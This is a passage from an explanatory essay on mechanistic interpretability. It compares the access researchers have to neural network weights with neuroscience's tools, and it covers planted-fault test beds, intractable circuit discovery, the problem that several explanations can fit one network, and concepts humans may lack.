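Finding a planted answer is good evidence that a method will work on other networks only if planting did not make the answer easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that it may have, because training a model on one narrow subject changes a small and readable part of its representations. A fault that develops during ordinary training might be spread more widely.

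The best evidence on whether results from planted faults carry over to other faults comes from Sheshadri and colleagues, who planted the same 14 faults in the same model in several ways. Tools that helped with one kind of training often failed with another. If a result doesn't carry over between two copies of one model with the same fault, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to a model whose faults nobody planted. The researchers recommend testing tools on models trained in many ways, since nobody knows which will resemble future systems.

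A planted network is still more like an ordinary one than a chip is like a brain, because the two networks have the same kinds of parts. An assumption about how units combine their inputs that holds for one will therefore usually hold for the other.

The difference in scale between a compiled program and a commercial model can be as great as that between the 6502 and a brain. But researchers can build a series of networks between the program and the model, while neuroscientists cannot build a similar series of machines. Gupta and colleagues suggest training networks to contain several circuits at once, and others could plant faults earlier in training or in larger models, to find out at what point a method stops working.

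Random controls avoid most of the problem because researchers can make them from the network they want to understand. But a method could pass every such control and still give the wrong mechanism, such as the Clock algorithm for a network that uses the Pizza algorithm.

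## What complete access to the weights changes

Anyone with a trained network's weights can read them all, record every activation and rerun the network as often as they like. No biologist can do this with a nervous system. Yet researchers disagreed for years about how a small network adds two numbers, and they still disagree about InceptionV1, although nobody in either dispute lacked data. Complete access evidently removes some of the difficulties biologists face, but not all of them.

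### Olah's list

Chris Olah described the advantages of studying neural networks rather than brains in a short essay, *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). He had often noticed how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, and he wanted his field to exploit the difference "as ruthlessly as possible".

Neuroscientists can record from only some neurons, cannot always choose which, and can show an animal only so many stimuli. Randi and colleagues needed 113 worms to cover two thirds of the pairs of neurons in the head. In a network, researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of images, without noise, and can return later to exactly the same neurons. Anthropic's team recorded Claude 3.5 Haiku's activity on all 10,000 two-digit additions, which exposed several wrong labels. But Jonas and Kording had perfect recordings of every transistor in their chip and still got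 misleading tuning curves. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, writes that a decade of major advances in recording from the brain has not produced a theory linking neurons' activity to intelligent behaviour in terms people can understand.

Researchers have a network's weights as well as its wiring, so they know the signs and strengths of its connections, which a connectome often leaves out. Olah adds that people know how each artificial neuron computes its output, so in principle they have everything they need to reason through the whole network. The cases support this advantage more than any other. Cammarata's team read the curve circuit off the weights, and Nanda's team found the addition network's frequencies in them. A network also has no peptides that carry signals outside the wiring. In a transformer, however, the weights alone don't determine which tokens influence which,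 because the attention patterns change with the input. Neuromodulators have a similar effect in animals.

Some networks have far fewer distinct neurons than brains do. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position in an image. If a layer covers a 100 by 100 grid, someone who understands one neuron understands 10,000 copies of it. Olah counts about 150 million neurons in V1, an early visual area of the human brain, and only about 1,000 in the early layers of InceptionV1, few enough for people to study each one. Biologists have a weaker version of this advantage when neurons of the same type share their properties, as Lappalainen and colleagues assumed for the fly. Language models also apply the same weights to every token, but they have so many distinct neurons that researchers can examine only samples by hand.

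In Olah's experience, one of the hardest problems is separating what makes a neuron fire from what merely accompanies it. A neuron that fires for photographs of dogs' heads might detect the whole head, an ear or a parting in the fur, and nobody has a full list of the possibilities. Researchers can avoid guessing by optimising an image to make the neuron fire, as Cammarata's team did, though Olah cautions that the extra constraints they put on these images can affect what appears in them. In InceptionV1, this method worked very well on curve detectors but did not show conclusively what the cat-and-car neuron does. Neuroscientists have tried something similar by training an artificial network to predict a real neuron's firing and then optimising images for the artificial neuron. Olah points out that these images may contain things that excite only the artificial neuron.

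Neuroscientists can switch chosen neurons on or off with light. In a trained network, researchers can set any neuron to any value and change single weights. Olah mentions an image generator that stopped drawing trees or windows when researchers disabled certain neurons, and a game-playing agent that they blinded to one enemy without harming its other skills. But researchers still have to choose how to intervene, and the choice affects the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compares two common kinds of ablation, setting neurons to zero and giving them values from other inputs, and finds that they give completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

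Finally, researchers with access to the weights can all study the same network. A neuroscientist who reports an interesting neuron soon loses it, because the probe has to come out or the animal dies, and a colleague's animals have different neurons. The worm is a partial exception, because every animal has the same neurons. Olah and his collaborators can all return to neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, which they know as a car detector. This shared access mattered most for the addition networks, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues could download the network that Zhong's team had called a Clock and test the claim. Outsiders cannot check the work on Haiku in this way, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights.

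What researchers learn about one network may also not apply to another. The Transmitter published an opinion piece in *The big picture* against calling artificial networks "model organisms", partly because the term leaves out how much shared evolutionary history explains. Biologists can expect some of what they learn from a fly to hold for a mouse because the two have a common ancestor. Two separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so researchers have to show that similar circuits formed in both.

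Researchers can also save a network at many points in training, or train it again from a different random start, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of the fly. Olah's list leaves out this advantage, but later researchers have used it a great deal. Nanda's team used saved versions to watch the addition algorithm form, and Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 to see how its neurons acquired their responses.

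### An appeal to neuroscientists

In 2026 Olah gave the keynote at Cosyne, a neuroscience conference in Lisbon. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), written by a neuroscientist in the audience, describes the talk. Olah listed his worries about AI, from new weapons to the possibility that AI systems deserve moral consideration. He told the audience they had two to three years to make a difference and asked them to help understand language models. He argued that these models have neurons, as brains do, and are easier to study, so if researchers can't understand them, they probably can't understand the brain either.

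The talk does not seem to have gone over well. The audience applauded a hostile question, and people posted memes in the conference chat. The writer accepted both of Olah's reasons but thought Olah had misjudged his listeners. Scientists who want to understand intelligent systems in general have mostly moved into AI research, while those who stayed in neuroscience want to understand animals and brains. The writer is "probably still more interested in worm intelligence than the superhuman variety".

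That is a disagreement about what to study, and Olah could still be right about access. But his second reason has the same weakness as the argument from the chip to the brain, and a worm's nervous system is vastly smaller than any useful language model.

### The systems compared

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science". Natural scientists look for mathematics that describes what they observe, while interpretability researchers already have an exact mathematical description and need experiments to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this with a biologist who knows every reaction in every cell of a body. They point out that a record of every step a network takes on one input formally proves what the network outputs for that input. The record is always available but usually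 far too long to explain anything to a person.

In the table comparing the systems, "unit behaviour" means the rule by which a part turns its inputs into an output, not what the part is for.

| System | Wiring known | Strengths known | Unit behaviour known | Free intervention | Ground truth | Understanding reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* chemotaxis | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly, by changing protein levels | No | Why adaptation stays exact |
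| Lazebnik's radio (imagined) | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Enough for simple repairs |
| 6502 chip, studied with neuroscience's methods | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in simulation | Yes | The clock and a memory signal, but not the adders |
| Worm | Nearly all | No | Partly | Partly, with light | No | Some circuits, but poor predictions of where signals go |
| Crab's pyloric rhythm | Yes | Differ between crabs | Differs between crabs | Partly | No | How such circuits work in general, not the settings of a given crab |
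| Fruit fly | Yes | Synapse counts only | Mostly assumed | Partly, with light | No | Parts of feeding, grooming and motion vision |
| Modular-addition network | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Nearly complete, with one step in dispute |
| InceptionV1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Curve detectors, with other neurons in dispute |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Yes, to Anthropic | Yes, to Anthropic | Yes | Yes, for Anthropic | No | Parts of the route to some answers |
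| Networks with planted circuits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the planted part | Known in advance, and some methods recover it |

Researchers had complete access to all the trained networks, yet they understand some far better than others. Biologists with much poorer access to *E. coli* got a better answer to their question than neuroscience's methods gave for the chip. The size of the system and the choice of question matter too. Exact adaptation is a question about one ratio, and the addition network's task can be stated in one line.

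Complete access to the weights removes a shortage of data, but investigators can still fail because the search for an explanation takes too long, because several explanations pass every test they apply, or because they lack the concepts to describe what they have found.

### Neuroscience's problems in machine learning

The Transmitter's *Trading places* describes how neuroscience and machine learning have been adopting each other's aims. Neuroscientists increasingly value prediction. The Brain-Score project, for example, ranks models by how well they predict brain recordings. Meanwhile, machine-learning researchers have begun to look for causal mechanisms, borrowing or reinventing neuroscience's tools. *Trading places* expresses doubt that this exchange alone will bring anyone closer to understanding neural systems.

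One variable can predict another without causing it, which is why Granger causality can mislead. The drug L-DOPA relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine, and it can also cause headaches. An algorithm might use the headaches to predict the relief, but a patient who took a painkiller for the headaches would still feel relief from the Parkinson's symptoms. Causal relations are those that still predict correctly after such interventions, so researchers have to manipulate the parts of a system to find them.

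Researchers can manipulate a network however they like, but an intervention can make part of the network appear to perform a function it doesn't, which the essay calls a localisation illusion. In an invented example, one neuron is 1 for French text and 0 for English, but nothing later in the network reads it. A second neuron would make the network answer in French if it rose above 0, but in normal use it never does. A researcher studies the average of the two neurons, which is 0.5 for French and 0 for English. During an English text, the researcher raises both neurons by 0.5 to give the average its French value, and the network answers in French. The experiment wrongly suggests that the network stores the language of a text in this pair of neurons and uses it to choose its answer.

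*Trading places* warns of a similar illusion with dimensionality reduction, where the summary can describe a model well on its training data but fail on new kinds of data. The essay also asks eight neuroscientists whether prediction can replace explanation, and whether mapping circuits is an adequate way to explain either deep networks or brains. It is pessimistic about circuits, partly because of mathematical proofs that they can be hard to find.

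### How hard it is to find a circuit

Suppose a researcher wants to find the smallest set of neurons that preserves a network's answer to one input when all the other neurons are switched off. Testing one set takes a single run of the network. But 100 neurons form about 10<sup>30</sup> possible sets, and a computer testing a billion sets a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all.

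*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2024) proves that many versions of circuit discovery are intractable for multilayer perceptrons, even though many other problems with huge numbers of candidates have shortcuts. A method that solved every case quickly would also solve a large family of other problems, such as finding the shortest tour of many cities, for which computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

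The intractable problems include finding the smallest circuit sufficient for a behaviour and finding the smallest set of neurons that changes the behaviour when a researcher ablates them, fixes their values, or copies in activations from another input. Accepting an approximate answer does not generally make these problems tractable. Many of them also stay hard when certain properties of the network or circuit are kept small.

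Some more modest questions can be answered quickly. A researcher can find the neurons that fire for every picture in one collection and for none in another by checking each neuron in turn. The researcher can also quickly find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient for the behaviour and contains at least one neuron it needs. In a network of 1,000 neurons, the researcher could list them in any order and switch off the first 500. If the network still gives the same answer, the researcher switches off the next 250, and if not, switches the last 250 back on. Repeating this with half as many neurons each time takes about ten steps and leaves a circuit that works but fails if the next neuron on the list is also switched off. This circuit may have hundreds more neurons than the smallest one that works.

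The intractability results concern the worst case. If computer scientists are right about the larger family of problems, no fast method works on every possible network. But the proofs rely on specially constructed networks, and training may never produce similar ones. People routinely solve large scheduling problems that are intractable in the same sense, and Adolfi and colleagues also show how to convert some circuit problems into others that have better-understood practical methods. So the results do not show that any network in use is impossible to understand, but they do mean that a method that works on one network may fail on the next, which is a good reason to test methods on planted circuits.

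Nanda and colleagues did not have to search through sets of neurons, because they had a hypothesis and the network has so few possible inputs that they could check it on all of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token prompts, which is too many to check, so a circuit that works on every tested prompt may fail on others.

A hypothesis about function can therefore save a great deal of work. *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition* (Adolfi and van Rooij, 2023) proves that working from the implementation is intractable even with many of the usual practical obstacles removed, and that approximation does not make it easier. The paper relates this result to the long dispute over whether to study cognition from its physical parts or from its functions. Barkai and Leibler started with the requirement of robust adaptation,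 which left them a few plausible mechanisms to compare. But there is no guarantee that anyone will think of the right hypothesis for a given network.

### Several explanations of one network

Non-identifiability in the crab's rhythm comes from a lack of measurements, and measuring a particular crab's cells would help. In a trained network, researchers already know every weight, but several descriptions of what the weights do can pass the same tests, and researchers can't choose between them by measuring the weights further.

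*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues as the most systematic demonstration that several explanations can fit the same network. They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, for which they could list every candidate explanation. They searched for explanations both by isolating a circuit and then interpreting it, and by starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and each had several interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network under intervention. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

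A toy network for XOR has two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons:

*h*<sub>1</sub> = max(0, *a* + *b*)

*h*<sub>2</sub> = max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

The network's output is *h*<sub>1</sub> − 2*h*<sub>2</sub>, and anything above one half counts as 1. Inputs 1 and 0 give 1 − 0 = 1, while inputs 1 and 1 give 2 − 2 = 0. One researcher says that *h*<sub>1</sub> detects "at least one", *h*<sub>2</sub> detects "both", and the network returns 1 when only the first is true. Another says that the two neurons together hold the number of ones in the input, and the network returns 1 when that number is odd. Copying either neuron's value alone from one run into another gives results that fit the first account, and copying both values together gives results that fit both accounts.

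These two accounts hardly conflict, because they describe the same steps at different levels of detail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that interpretations always depend on a chosen level of abstraction and so cannot be unique. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly hold that the best explanation depends on its intended use. Someone who has to guarantee a model's safety needs a more precise explanation than someone who wants to steer it roughly.

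Redundant parts create a more serious ambiguity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which neurons A and B both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone, B alone, and the two together all reproduce the network's behaviour, and preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Changing one neuron at a time works better. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the output stays at 1 because of B, but it would be 0 if the circuit were A alone. Only the account with both neurons predicts all such results. Being able to change any neuron helps a great deal here, but redundant routes in a large network may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows which set of interventions would be enough.

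In a large enough network, matching the output is bound to be a weak test of a circuit. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with few connections in common can reproduce the same behaviour. As an invented example, suppose 20 connections each add between 0 and 1 to a score. They form about a million subsets, whose totals all lie between 0 and 20. If we divide that range into 20,000 steps of 0.001, each step contains 52 subsets on average. All the subsets in one step give the same answer, as long as the model's decision does not depend on a difference that small. The proof also shows that some of these circuits overlap very little, but it does not show that the network relies on any one of them by itself.

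Results from real language models are more mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the input texts but not the task led to different circuits that did the same job. The paper compares this to degeneracy in biology, where different structures perform the same function. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own alternative circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. If so, it matters which circuit a company files as evidence about its model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tests every subset of chosen groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high, so researchers can measure how serious the problem is in a given case.

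Researchers who only want to predict a behaviour can use whichever circuit predicts it best, but to remove a dangerous ability they have to find every circuit that can produce it, because the ability remains if any one of them still works.

### Concepts that people may lack

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the machine that runs it. Someone with both can run the program without knowing what its variables stand for. The variables may not correspond to any idea that people already have.

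Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept alien if a model uses it and no explanation could make a person understand it. Interpretability can succeed only if such concepts are rare or unimportant, which is roughly their Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that contains explanatory knowledge, up to some level of complexity, and the weak form is that they can understand most of it. People may take as much time as they need and use notes and other tools, but the explanation has to be fairly short. Its length should grow more slowly than the number of weights and should not depend on the number of possible inputs.

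Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for the principle or define the level of complexity, so nobody can test it properly yet. They name two hypotheses that would support it. One is that all large enough networks, perhaps given similar data or tasks, learn the same concepts. If people share those concepts, networks' concepts should become less foreign to us as networks grow. The other, weaker hypothesis is that people can learn a network's concepts even if they would never have used them on their own.

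Several findings fit the weaker hypothesis. One network adds hours on a clock by multiplying cosines, which no person does, and some of InceptionV1's features surprised the researchers who found them. People can understand both once somebody explains them. But these examples are a biased sample, because researchers mostly publish what they have understood. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. Alien concepts might explain some of the failures, or the tools might be too weak.

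Familiar concepts can also fit a network badly. According to the account of the Cosyne keynote, Anthropic's researchers found activations in language models that correspond to joy, anger and other emotions. The activations follow whichever emotion is relevant at the current token, and the researchers found no evidence of a lasting emotional state in the model. They could record the activations easily, but they could not determine from the recordings alone how far the word "emotion" applies.

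Researchers also can't avoid the problem by learning features from the data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that sparse autoencoders, which seem to find features without human guidance, rely on the assumptions that only a few features are active at once and that each corresponds to a direction in the activations. If these assumptions are wrong for some part of a network, training on more activations will not correct them.

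Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more confident that there is an explanation to find. They argue that a trained network contains exactly one correct explanation of its own behaviour, which they call the ur-explanation. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science that it would be a miracle if relativity made satellite navigation possible without being at least close to true. Likewise, they argue, it would be a miracle if networks predicted new data so well without representing something real, or if a researcher's account correctly predicted the activations in every layer but was completely wrong about the mechanism.

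The last step is useful because it requires more than matching outputs, and matching outputs alone would not distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. But the argument does not show that the explanation is unique, because two accounts can both be approximately true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also cite Nanda's work on modular addition as an example of a faithful explanation, but one step of that explanation is now in doubt.

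Lillicrap and Kording argued that an explanation of a network that recognises objects can be too long to use, even if it is made entirely of familiar concepts. If Explanatory Optimism is true, even these networks have explanations short enough for a person to follow. AI agents can already describe neurons one at a time, which makes a long explanation much easier to produce, but someone still has to find a shorter one, if one exists.
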